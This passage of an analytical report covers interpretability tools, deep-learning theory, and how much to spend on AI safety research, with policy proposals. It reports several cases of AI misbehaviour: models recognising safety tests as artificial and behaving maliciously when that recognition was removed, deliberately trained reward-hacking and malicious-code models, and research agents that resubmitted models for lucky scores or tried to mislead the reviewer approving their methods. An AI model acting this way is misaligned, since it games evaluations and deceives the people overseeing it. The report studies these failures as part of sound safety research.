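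Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a different tool, the Jacobian lens. It translates the model's state partway through a calculation into a list of words that the model is disposed to say, now or later. It works in three steps:

1. Measure how a small change to the state at a middle layer would change the state at the last layer, both for the current token and for later ones.
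2. Average this effect over many positions in 1,000 prompts, which gives one table of numbers, J, for each layer.
3. Multiply a new middle-layer state by J, then apply the model's usual method for turning its last state into word scores.

The averaging removes effects that depend on a single prompt, leaving the words a state tends to encourage in general, even if the model doesn't say them this time. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", it only counted to five. The lens also showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer, and words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness".

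In Anthropic's safety tests, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" when the model's answer mentioned neither. In some tests it also showed "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the situation as artificial. When the researchers removed those patterns, the model sometimes behaved maliciously where it had behaved well. Anthropic had found a similar effect with other tools before it released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025.

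This is probably the most valuable result in interpretability so far, because it casts doubt on safety tests that a model appears to pass. But removing the patterns may have other effects. A model that can no longer represent fiction may misread a harmless story, so its behaviour after the change may not match its behaviour in a real situation.

The lens also picked up signs of bad behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into two models. It showed "reward" and "bias" in one that exploited flaws in its scoring, and "secretly" and "trick" in one disposed to write malicious code. But the lens gives a long list of likely words, so people who already know about the behaviour can easily find some that seem to fit.

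Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens is incomplete. Unless researchers extend it, it finds only single-token concepts, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the model's layers. Some outside checking has begun. *J-Space* reproduced a small example on an open model. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes an assessment by Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of the brain that inspired the work.

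The researchers also used their findings to train a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and the improvement largely disappeared when they removed the new patterns from its internal state. If this works in larger tests, laboratories would have both commercial and safety reasons to pay for such research.

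Outside the large laboratories, Goodfire has used its tools to find problems in training data for models as large as Kimi K3, according to its technology chief, Dan Balsam, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. Researchers also found a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease by examining a model trained to detect it, according to *a technical primer on mechanistic interpretability*. Biomarkers need a lot of clinical testing before doctors can use them, so it is too early to count this as a medical return.

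### Cammarata's claim that networks are easy to read

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that the sparse autoencoder programme had tried to solve a problem that barely exists. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* claims that most neurons, the small units that make up a network, have one main meaning. He judged this to be true of about 70% of 500 neurons chosen at random from GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model, according to Hindustan Times.

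Cammarata's best example is a neuron in an old image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He helped make it famous as a neuron with unrelated meanings. He now thinks it detects V shapes, because it also responds to foxes' faces and the corners of pool tables, and round shapes suppress it.

He attributes many other odd combinations to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron's meaning grows by association. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron had two unrelated meanings.

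News reports compared the 70% with a figure of 1.7% from 2023, when Cammarata worked at OpenAI, but the two numbers measure different things. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote a short description of each neuron, and the researchers scored each description by how well it accounted for the neuron's activity. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports a little over 1,000 descriptions with a score of at least 0.8. That is about 0.3% of the model's 307,200 neurons, so the 1.7% must come from a looser standard. The 70%, from 2026, reflects a judgement that a neuron has one main meaning. *I Can See Everything*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, also warns against treating the change as a like-for-like improvement.

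With 500 neurons, the 70% figure has a margin of error of only about four percentage points either way. It depends much more on how strictly Cammarata decided what counts as one meaning. Someone determined to find a common theme can connect almost any two things, so a better test would be to write down each neuron's meaning and have other people use it to predict the neuron's response to new text.

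Cammarata reports a higher figure for Qwen3-32B, a newer open model. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and he counts these two "poles" separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. The model has about 1.6 million neurons, so the unexplained share would be 65,000–130,000 poles.

Neel Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples have more than one meaning. He also doubts that understanding neurons one at a time would make a model safe. A neuron that detects pointed objects could contribute to a dangerous plan when it fires with one for socks. Qwen3-32B's neurons form more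 than a trillion pairs, and a plan could involve many more than two neurons.

Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* notes that the essay has not been peer reviewed. The technical paper meant to explain its methods had not appeared when the essay came out, and Cammarata describes the counts as preliminary. If they hold up, researchers could study a model's own parts without training a second network for each layer. That would make interpretability cheaper, but it would not solve the problem of combinations.

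### Models built to be interpretable

Guide Labs trains its models to use concepts that people have already named, which many engineers expect to make a model worse. In August 2026 the company published a test of that belief, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), and released details of Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights.

Steerling has an extra layer just before its output. Every prediction passes through this layer as a sum of contributions from about 33,000 named concepts, plus a remainder for anything those concepts do not cover. Suppose the model gives the word "insulin" a score of 9, of which 5 comes from "diabetes", 2 from "medication" and 2 from the remainder. Removing "diabetes" lowers the score to exactly 4. With an ordinary model, an engineer would have to estimate the effect by experiment.

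The company trained models with and without this layer to measure how much it hurt performance, using amounts of compute that differed by a factor of up to 1,000. It tested both ordinary language models and diffusion models, which fill in missing words instead of always predicting the next one. The layer made the models slightly worse, and this effect did not grow with compute. Larger models also relied more on the named concepts and less on the remainder.

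The company then trained Steerling-8B on about 1.35 trillion tokens. Its average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of similarly sized open models trained with 2–16 times as much compute. This comparison is weak evidence of how much interpretability reduces performance, and the controlled experiments are much better evidence, because the other models differed in their data and training methods as well as their compute.

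Steerling is still far from the scale of the largest models. By the usual formula, it took about 6.5 × 10²² operations to train, less than a hundredth of Epoch's low estimate for GPT-4o. The small experiments predicted its final error to within 0.11, which is a wide margin, because under DeepMind's scaling law a model of this size would need about ten times the compute to reduce its error by that much. A growing penalty could therefore go unnoticed for some time. The results also come from the company itself.

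Naming the concepts also required Guide Labs to build a system that labelled more than a trillion tokens of text. A model could still represent something important in the remainder, particularly a kind of deception that nobody had thought to name. The approach looks most useful where the relevant concepts are known in advance, as in medicine or lending.

### Tuning large models with small ones

The science of deep learning has had a more easily measured success with µP (maximal update parametrisation), a method for transferring training settings from a small network to a large one.

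The best learning rate usually depends on width because a wider network has more weights feeding into each neuron. At the start of training the weights are random, so their effects partly cancel, and the total grows only with the square root of the width. Training changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the effects of those changes add up and grow in proportion to the width. A set-up that corrects only for the random weights' effects will make a wide network change too much at each step.

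Suppose each neuron has 256 inputs of typical size 1, and training moves every weight by about 0.001 per step. If all the changes push the same way, the neuron's output moves by 0.256. In a network with 8,192 inputs per neuron, the same learning rate would move the output by 8.2, which could easily ruin the training run. Dividing the learning rate by 32 brings the movement back to 0.256. µP uses this rule for the middle layers and other rules for the first and last layers and the starting weights.

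Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues tested the method in their 2022 paper *Tensor Programs V*. They tuned a model with 13 million weights and transferred the settings to BERT-large, a Google design with 350 million. The resulting model beat the published scores for BERT-large, and all the tuning took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. They then used a model with 40 million weights to tune a 6.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3. It also beat the published scores, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the main training run.

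Trying ten learning rates on the full GPT-3 model would take ten training runs, whereas µP would need the equivalent of 1.07, a saving of 89%. But few laboratories would tune a very large model with repeated full runs. They would guess from experience, or fit an empirical rule to several smaller runs, as the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek did in 2024. µP's real benefit is its improvement over these cheaper methods, which is smaller and varies between laboratories. µP also does not reliably transfer every setting, and works poorly for those that stop a network from memorising its training data.

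### What a 1% saving is worth

OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, so a discovery that made all of it 1% more efficient would be worth $500 million a year. That is more than total spending on research into model mechanisms, which is an estimated $350 million. The table shows the saving if the discovery applies to only part of the budget. It assumes, as before, that half of OpenAI's compute is for research and that final training runs use about a tenth of that half.

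| Where the saving applies | Budget | Value of 1% | Saving needed to equal $350 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute | $50 billion | $500 million | 0.7% |
| Research compute | $25 billion | $250 million | 1.4% |
| Final training runs | $2.5 billion | $25 million | 14% |

The middle row is the most relevant to µP, because better rules for choosing training settings would help with experiments as well as final runs. A theory of which calculations a model can safely skip when answering users could affect the other half of the budget.

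A 1% improvement is small for this industry. If better algorithms make compute 2.8 times as effective each year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, they deliver a 1% improvement about every three and a half days. Theory would save OpenAI $500 million if it accounted for only about 1% of a year's progress. Nobody has measured theory's share, and most improvements probably still come from trial and error.

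The comparison also looks better for the science of deep learning than for research on mechanisms as a whole, because most of the $350 million pays for interpretability, which usually aims to make models safer or easier to control rather than cheaper to run. A laboratory would probably spend the saving on more experiments, so investors might never see lower bills.

### The case for a theory, and its critics

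Simon and colleagues argued in April 2026 that successes like µP belong to a single emerging theory. They compared deep learning to the steam engine, which engineers built before anyone understood thermodynamics. Thermodynamics later explained much more than engines, and they hoped a theory of deep learning would also explain other kinds of learning, including the brain's.

One law they cite concerns how sharply a network's error curves around its current weights. The weights can be pictured as a ball on the side of a bowl. Each training step multiplies the ball's distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the bowl's sharpness. With η at 0.01 and λ at 150, the ball crosses to the other side and ends up half as far from the bottom. With λ at 250, it ends up one and a half times as far away. The jumps grow with each step whenever λ is above 2/η, which is 200 in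 this case.

In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that training usually does not fail when the sharpness reaches 2/η, even though engineers might expect it to. With a simple form of training, the sharpness rises to about 2/η and stays near it, while the error continues to fall unevenly. Researchers call this the edge of stability. Simon's team wants this kind of result because it provides a numerical prediction that an experiment could easily contradict. But engineers had found learning rates that worked long before anyone could explain why they did.

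Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, think that a lot of research in this area explains puzzles that hardly ever arise in practice. They examine three popular ones:

- In double descent, a network's error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the network grows. The effect usually disappears with the ordinary precautions against memorising data.
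- In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones. Researchers see it mostly on small, artificial problems.
- The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a large untrained network contains a much smaller one that could learn equally well alone. Researchers have found these small networks mainly by training the large one first, which defeats the purpose.

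The three papers that introduced these ideas had received 7,272 citations from other researchers by June 2025. At three leading conferences in 2024, 389 accepted papers mentioned at least one of them. These counts show how much attention the puzzles get, but not how much money or effort went into them, because a mention can be a single sentence.

The criticism is partly true by definition, because Jeffares and van der Schaar chose phenomena that rarely appear in practical work. They also think such puzzles can be useful as tests of broader theories. Grokking, for example, led other researchers to notice a numerical fault in a common calculation and develop a more stable version. Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend asking whether an explanation would apply to anything else. µP passes that test, unlike a theory that explains only grokking on small sums.

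### Amodei against Hendrycks and Hiscott

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for speeding up interpretability in an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He called people's ignorance of how their own AI works "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", a line quoted in *Tracing Thought in Language Models*. He wants a way to examine models from inside because a deceptive model would behave well whenever it thought its developers were watching.

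Amodei expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose advanced models within five to ten years, but he thought AI as capable as a country of brilliant experts could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. On those timelines, reliable diagnosis would come too late. He therefore urged other companies and academics to work more on interpretability, and said Anthropic was aiming for tools that could reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

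Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott replied the next month in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that a large neural network is a complex system, like the weather or a brain, whose behaviour comes from a huge number of small interactions. An explanation short enough for a person to understand would leave out too much of what matters. They would start by studying large patterns in AI models that correspond to traits such as honesty, much as meteorologists forecast a storm without following individual molecules.

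Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla picks the right letter in multiple-choice questions. They identified some of the parts involved, but their explanation was much less complete when they replaced the usual letters with random ones. Hendrycks and Hiscott see the disappointing results from sparse autoencoders as another example of the same pattern.

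Both sides have an interest in the answer. Anthropic has a large interpretability team and a stake in Goodfire, while Hendrycks helped develop the whole-model approach he recommends. Some mechanistic researchers share his doubts about how much their work can explain. Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research, has said that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter", according to *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay by Dean Ball.

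So far the practical results favour Hendrycks and Hiscott on method. Linear probes work well without explaining any individual part of a model, and even the Jacobian lens shows a model's overall state rather than tracing each step of its reasoning. Cammarata's findings would be the best evidence for the mechanistic side if other researchers confirmed them. Neither side thinks developers should judge models by their behaviour alone, so they disagree mainly about how to divide an interpretability budget.

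Amodei's point about urgency does not depend on which method works better. The tools available in 2026 can reveal some problems, but none can show that a model has no problems, and his target date is only a year away. Blind contests like the one Schmidt Sciences is organising would test both methods fairly.

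## Limits on spending more, and proposals to shift the balance

Doubling the estimated $350 million a year for research on model mechanisms would take roughly 350 more researchers. An additional $250 million inside the laboratories would employ 100 people at $2.5 million each for pay and compute, and an additional $100 million outside them would employ 250 at perhaps $400,000 each. According to the 2025 field-growth count, there were only 604 technical AI safety researchers worldwide, so funding could easily grow faster than the number of researchers available to hire.

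### People and pay

The shortage of researchers who can lead projects is probably worst in the first year or two. Researchers wrote 657 papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2025, so there must already be many students and part-time contributors with some of the training. Until they are ready to lead projects, some of any extra money will go to higher pay for people who already do the work. In 1998, the economist Austan Goolsbee found this pattern in US government research spending. He estimated that ignoring the higher wages could overstate the effectiveness of research funding by 30–50%.

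Experienced researchers are expensive even for short projects. In an Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) paid safety researchers $150 an hour, a rate that comes to $300,000 for a full working year. A one-year Schmidt Sciences grant of the smallest size offered would pay for one such researcher, with nothing left for chips.

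Companies can offer far more. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta disputed the details, and such offers go to very few people. One bonus of that size would equal the estimated amount that all outside funders spend on research into model mechanisms in a year.

### Access to leading models

Most outside researchers study models much less capable than the best ones. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) recorded the largest open model used in each of 184 interpretability papers. Of the papers since February 2023, 61% used models that scored below 40% on the exam benchmark where Chinchilla scored 67.6% and guessing would score 25%.

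Some of the research on small models is sensible, just as a biologist may choose to study a fruit fly rather than an elephant. But researchers can't use a small model to learn how a large one plans a deception that the small one is incapable of. The survey ends in 2024, and small models have become much better since then.

Companies that keep their weights private also influence which models outsiders study. In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (2025), Bau, McGrath and colleagues complained that researchers who wanted to examine reasoning models had to use DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, because OpenAI gave no access to the internals of its own reasoning models. OpenAI released two open reasoning models in August 2025, which weakens the complaint, though its best models remain closed. Bau directs a service that would benefit from the policies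 he recommends, and McGrath is Goodfire's chief scientist.

### Computing power

Gemma Scope, a large interpretability project that Google DeepMind published in 2024, is a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders. DeepMind reported using over 20% of the compute that trained GPT-3, or about 6 × 10²² operations. At a quarter of a modern chip's peak speed and $2 per chip-hour, that compute would take 70,000 chip-hours and cost $140,000.

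The team also saved about 20 pebibytes of the models' internal activity. Storing all of it for a month at an ordinary cloud price of $20 per terabyte would cost about $450,000, three times as much as the computing. Neither figure includes salaries or failed experiments.

A university group with eight good chips would need a year to repeat the computing, and many groups have less. In a 2024 survey of 50 academics at 35 institutions, Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University found that two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing power at three out of five or lower. Only 10% had access to Nvidia's H100 chips. The sample is small, and academics who are short of chips may have been more likely to respond.

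But outsiders do not need to repeat Gemma Scope, because Google DeepMind gave the results away. For some projects, paying one well-equipped team to build a public tool is cheaper than buying chips for everyone.

### The National Deep Inference Fabric

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) shares the models themselves. It keeps large open models running on central computers and lets researchers experiment on them from their own laptops, in four steps:

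1. The researcher writes a short program that names the parts of the model to read or change.
2. NNsight, a free software package, turns the program into a list of operations and sends it to NDIF.
3. NDIF runs the model and carries out the researcher's operations at the right points in the calculation.
4. The researcher gets back only the values that the program asked to save.

In one demonstration, the program sets three neurons in a Llama model to a high value while the model completes "The truth is the". This makes the model output "lie" instead of "truth".

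Sharing saves a lot of money because the largest models need many expensive chips. The 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 takes up about 810 gigabytes, so it needs at least 11 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. If twenty groups each kept a copy running all year at $2 per chip-hour, they would pay $3.9 million in total. One shared copy would cost $193,000, though the groups might have to queue.

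Northeastern University (2024) announced in May of that year that the National Science Foundation (NSF) had granted it $9 million for NDIF. NDIF also uses DeltaAI, a publicly funded computing cluster. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spend $9 million on long-lived assets about every six and a half minutes.

NDIF removes most of the engineering work, but it can't provide access to a closed model unless the owner agrees. Bau and colleagues propose that companies run the same software on their own machines, keep the weights private, and limit how much data researchers can take out. This would be much safer than handing over the weights, but users might still collect enough internal data to help train a copy.

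### Choosing the questions

More money will not settle whether researchers should trace individual neurons, look for broad patterns or develop mathematical theory. The memorandum from the Federation of American Scientists suggests that NIST, the American standards agency, could develop common measures of interpretability, but says it may be too early to do so. Without such measures, a funder can't easily tell whether its grants worked.

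Disagreement about approaches is a better reason to spread money across them than to withhold it. If five approaches each have an independent 20% chance of producing a reliable test for deception, funding all five gives a 67% chance that at least one succeeds. However, each approach needs enough money for a fair trial, and some may fail for the same reason.

### AI systems as researchers

AI systems may be able to do some of this research. In August 2026 Chen and colleagues reported that agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 could find training methods that reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, flattery and inventing facts.

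Five agents worked on each problem simultaneously for up to 48 hours and could read one another's results. They read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour on one chip, and saw its scores on three to five tests before trying again. For all ten problems, the best method also improved the score on another test the agents had not seen.

The study compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each to propose a method. On all seven problems the researchers tackled, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

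An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents cost about $960 for 48 hours. Some 150 half-hour training runs would add about $225 if a chip costs $3 an hour. Not counting the tests, the whole search costs about as much as eight hours of one person's work.

The comparison is unfair to the humans, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents got roughly 150 attempts at each problem and saw their scores, while each human idea got one attempt. The scoring also put single attempts at a disadvantage. It multiplied the improvements on the separate tests before taking an average, so a method that closed 40% of the gap on four tests and did nothing on the fifth scored zero.

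In a harder trial, agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The trial measured only the same ten problems, and nobody tested whether the gains would survive further training.

The agents also cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts. Most of these cases were harmless: an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a higher score by chance. In eight cases, agents tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their methods. None of these attempts became a reported result, but a more determined agent might be harder to catch.

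This is good evidence that compute can replace some scarce labour when there is a reliable score to improve. Interpretability mostly lacks such a score, because explanations of a large model are still harder to grade than a test of flattery. An agent rewarded for convincing explanations might learn to produce ones that are convincing but wrong. If researchers agree on a good measure, the field could quickly go from being short of people to being short of chips, which the frontier laboratories have and universities do not.

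### How much would be worth spending

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, estimates the best level of spending from the value of the lives it might save. He starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. His formula for the remaining risk can be written as:

risk = (1 − φ)δ + φδ(1 − ξ)^s

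- δ is the chance of human extinction if nobody spends anything, which he sets at 1% over ten years.
- φ is the share of that risk which spending could ever remove, set at half.
- ξ is the part of the removable risk that one full year's GDP would remove, also set at half.
- s is total spending, measured in years of GDP.

With these values, Jones finds that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He also tried 10 million random combinations of assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero for a third of the combinations. These results all leave out the welfare of future generations, and including it would justify spending more.

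The 15.8% is hard to reconcile with Jones's value of $10 million per life. GDP per person is about $85,000, so spending 15.8% of it each year for ten years would cost each American about $134,000. Lowering the risk of death by 0.33 percentage points is worth only $33,000 per person at Jones's value. The March 2025 draft appears to count ten years of spending as one, which would make its recommended shares much too high.

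One can argue for spending smaller sums without relying on Jones's model. If each of 340 million American lives is valued at $10 million, doubling the $350 million for research into how models work would pay for itself by lowering everyone's risk of death by about one in ten million. The first few hundred million dollars probably achieve much more per dollar than Jones assumes for trillions. But nobody has measured the effect, and such a small reduction in risk is nearly impossible to check.

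Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption each year to avoid existential risk, even on a low estimate of the danger. This figure measures the value of removing the risk, not how much of it a government's research budget can remove.

### A fixed share of laboratory compute

A minimum share for safety that applied to all laboratories would weaken the pressure on each to spend less on safety than its rivals. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. According to Gan (2026) in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes a minimum share of compute for safety research that outsiders can inspect.

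The table applies three shares to the five leading laboratories' estimated $88 billion of research compute in 2026.

| Share of research compute | Amount per year | Per technical safety researcher, if there are 604 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $880 million | $1.5 million |
| 5% | $4.4 billion | $7.3 million |
| One-third | $29 billion | $49 million |

Researchers could probably use a 1% share, since the middle estimate for an interpretability researcher at a laboratory already includes $1.5 million of compute. That share would be almost six times the estimated $150 million that the laboratories spend on compute for interpretability. Researchers could not spend a one-third share well today unless automated agents did much of the work or the definition of safety became very broad.

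Gan models where the extra compute for safety research should come from. In his example, a laboratory starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers, and faces a 75% chance of catastrophe during an 18-month period of rapid progress. Raising safety's share to 14.8% by taking compute from customers lowers that chance to 58%. Using more of the safety compute early lowers it further, to 51%, with the same loss to customers, because early findings make every later model safer.

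Taking the compute from capability research also gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives. But it delays the end of the rapid period, after which the laboratory can give customers the chips that capability research no longer needs. Gan finds that the laboratory gives up less by taking compute from customers if they would receive more than about 64% of all compute once the rapid period ends. Otherwise, some should come from capability research too. He also notes that one laboratory's accounts show at least 73% of its compute spending going to uses other than serving paying customers, and that at that level, taking compute from research gives up less in any case.

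The percentages are useful for comparing policies but are not forecasts. The 75% and the rate at which safety research reduces danger are both assumptions. If safety compute achieved a tenth as much as he assumes, taking some of that compute from research would be much harder to justify.

Earmarking would also be hard to enforce. Cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but telling safety research from capability research is much harder. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, came partly from safety researchers and helped turn language models into popular products. A laboratory could meet its quota by relabelling such work as safety research.

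The laboratory could also supply its oldest chips, or argue about what the percentage applies to, as the dispute over OpenAI's 20% pledge showed. Requiring it to publish the research would make relabelling easier to spot. Publication would work well for interpretability, but less well for findings that could help someone misuse a model.

A quota for interpretability alone would be riskier than one for safety. It would have protected research on sparse autoencoders just as Google DeepMind was deciding that other work was a better use of its researchers' time.

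### Public grants and public computers

Grants address the problem that companies can't keep all the benefits of basic research, and public computers help academics who lack chips. The American government has recently put more effort into public computers. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, and for a lasting version of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers computing time, data and models. The AI Forge grants closely match the research programme the plan called for.

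NAIRR began as a pilot in January 2024. The Center for AI Policy's *A Potential Force-Multiplier for AI Research Investments* (2025) puts its first federal funding at $30 million and lists about $51 million of support from Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. NSF says the pilot has since supported over 800 projects. If all the initial funding and support had gone to chips for those projects, each would have had about $100,000, which is less than the computing for Gemma Scope cost.

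| Later NSF investment | Amount | What it mainly pays for |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR Operations Center | $35 million over five years | Coordination, training and a web portal |
| Up to ten regional AI hubs | $100 million | Coordination and training |
| Research data systems | $83 million | Data services |

The operations centre's budget of $7 million a year (Bruch, 2026) will make NAIRR permanent but buy few chips. NSF expects states, universities, companies and donors to supply most of the hubs' computing power. The data funding, which the Morgridge Institute for Research reported in July 2026, supports many sciences. Neither the centre, the hubs nor the data funding is specifically for studying how AI models work.

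Congress has supported more funding for research than the White House has. For the 2026 fiscal year, it gave NSF 3% less than in 2025 but more than twice what the President requested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*. Committees in the House and Senate proposed $25 million and $30 million, respectively, for the NAIRR pilot that year.

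The President has asked Congress to cut NSF's budget for 2027 by more than half, to $4 billion, according to George Mason University. The same request includes $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers at two national laboratories, R&D World reports. NSF has also cancelled many grants since April 2025, including some on AI and detecting fake videos, according to GovExec's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026). If Congress agreed to the cuts, there could be fewer academics to use the new supercomputers.

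Watney asked Congress in 2023 for an interpretability effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project. That project cost about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars over 13 years, or roughly $500 million a year in today's money. This is only about 40% more than the world's estimated spending on research into how models work, so money is less of an obstacle than the comparison suggests. But interpretability researchers have no measure of progress like the geneticists' count of how many of the genome's three billion letters they had read.

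Grants for people and shared services would help most now. Another $9 million for a service like NDIF would help many groups at once, and a five-year training grant would give students a reason to enter the field and stay.

### Required access for outside researchers

A law could require frontier laboratories to let approved outsiders study their models' internals. Anthropic's 2025 auditing experiment showed how much such access can help. Providing access would also cost far less than building models for academics to study.

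Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and can appoint independent experts to do so. But an expert checking for a list of risks has less freedom than a scientist studying how a model does arithmetic.

A research right would need rules about who qualifies, what researchers may publish, and how soon the company must fix a problem they find. NDIF-style access reduces the risk of theft, but the company controls the machines, so a government would need some way to check that outsiders were studying the same model that customers use.

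Companies would also object that outsiders might reveal commercial secrets, and some outsiders would. But the law could start with only a few outside teams, and with models that companies have already released. A government might also pay for the chips, since the company would otherwise bear much of the cost of findings that everyone could use.

### Prizes and purchase commitments

A funder that offers a prize or a purchase commitment pays only for results. In an advance market commitment, the funder promises to buy a future product if it meets set terms. Governments and the Gates Foundation used a $1.5 billion advance market commitment to encourage companies to supply pneumococcal vaccines to poor countries. The Federation of American Scientists recommends both prizes and advance market commitments for interpretability.

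A government could offer a $20 million prize for a tool that finds hidden bad behaviour in nine out of ten test models and raises few false alarms on ordinary ones. A team with a 10% chance of winning should spend no more than $2 million on the attempt, unless it also expects customers or fame. A small team might not have that much, so the government would need to offer grants as well.

The test models are the weak point, because contestants might become very good at finding behaviours that the organisers planted but still miss ones that arise naturally. The Schmidt Sciences competition could show how serious this problem is before a government commits a large sum.

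The Federation of American Scientists also wants federal agencies to prefer interpretable systems when they buy AI. An agency could add the expected cost of unexplained failures to each bid. Suppose one system costs $10 million and has a 2% chance of causing $100 million of damage, while a rival that engineers can inspect costs $10.5 million and has a 1% chance of causing the same damage. With expected damage included, the totals are $12 million and $11.5 million, so the agency would choose the rival.

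Such a preference would create demand for products like those of Guide Labs, but agencies don't know those probabilities. They might reward a model for neatly named concepts even if it actually produced its answers some other way. Purchase preferences make more sense for narrow uses, such as reading medical scans, where an agency can test whether the explanations help people catch errors.

### A levy on compute

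Jones ends his study by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research, but he does not work out a plan. A 0.1% levy on the four companies' estimated $530 billion of AI spending would raise $530 million a year, more than all current spending on research into how models work. A 1% levy would raise $5.3 billion, far more than the field could absorb soon.

Neither rate would noticeably slow construction. Even the 1% levy would equal only a sixth of what a data centre saves on the same equipment in a state that waives a 6% sales tax. While chips are scarce, chipmakers would probably pay part of the levy through lower profits, because buyers already bid for everything the factories can make.

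A levy is therefore a way to raise money rather than to restrain AI. Its revenue would be steadier than donations, and it would make the companies that build AI pay for studying it. Companies could avoid a high national rate by building abroad, and a later government could spend the revenue on something else. The levy would also tax the chips that safety researchers use unless the law exempted them.

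### Slower development

Slowing the development of new models would give researchers more time, which more funding can't always do. An interpretability team that needs two years to understand a model will always be behind if a very different one replaces it every six months. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but they did not do so. In 2026 Dario Amodei also called for slower progress and for using the time on safety research.

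In Gan's model, some of the danger comes from each advance in capability and some from every month that people use a dangerous system. Slowing down does not by itself make an advance less dangerous, and it means that people use each system for longer. It helps only if safety researchers learn enough in the extra months to outweigh the danger added by longer use.

He finds that modest delays to capability research can lower the risk of catastrophe a lot once customers have given up much of their compute. In the most expensive plan he tests, taking compute only from customers lowers that risk from 75% to 30%. Allowing capability research to slow as well lowers it to 21%, with no milestone more than three months late. This result has the same weakness as his others, because it depends on his assumption about how quickly safety research reduces the risk.

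Competition is a bigger obstacle to a slowdown than cost. Gan models it as a rule that no capability may arrive more than 12 months late, but a laboratory with a three-month lead could not safely wait that long. A slowdown therefore needs an agreement among the leading laboratories, and eventually among countries, with some way to check how they use their chips.

It would also do little for interpretability unless the laboratories changed how they used those chips. If they moved compute from training models to serving customers, they could keep buying hardware at the present rate and hire no additional interpretability researchers.
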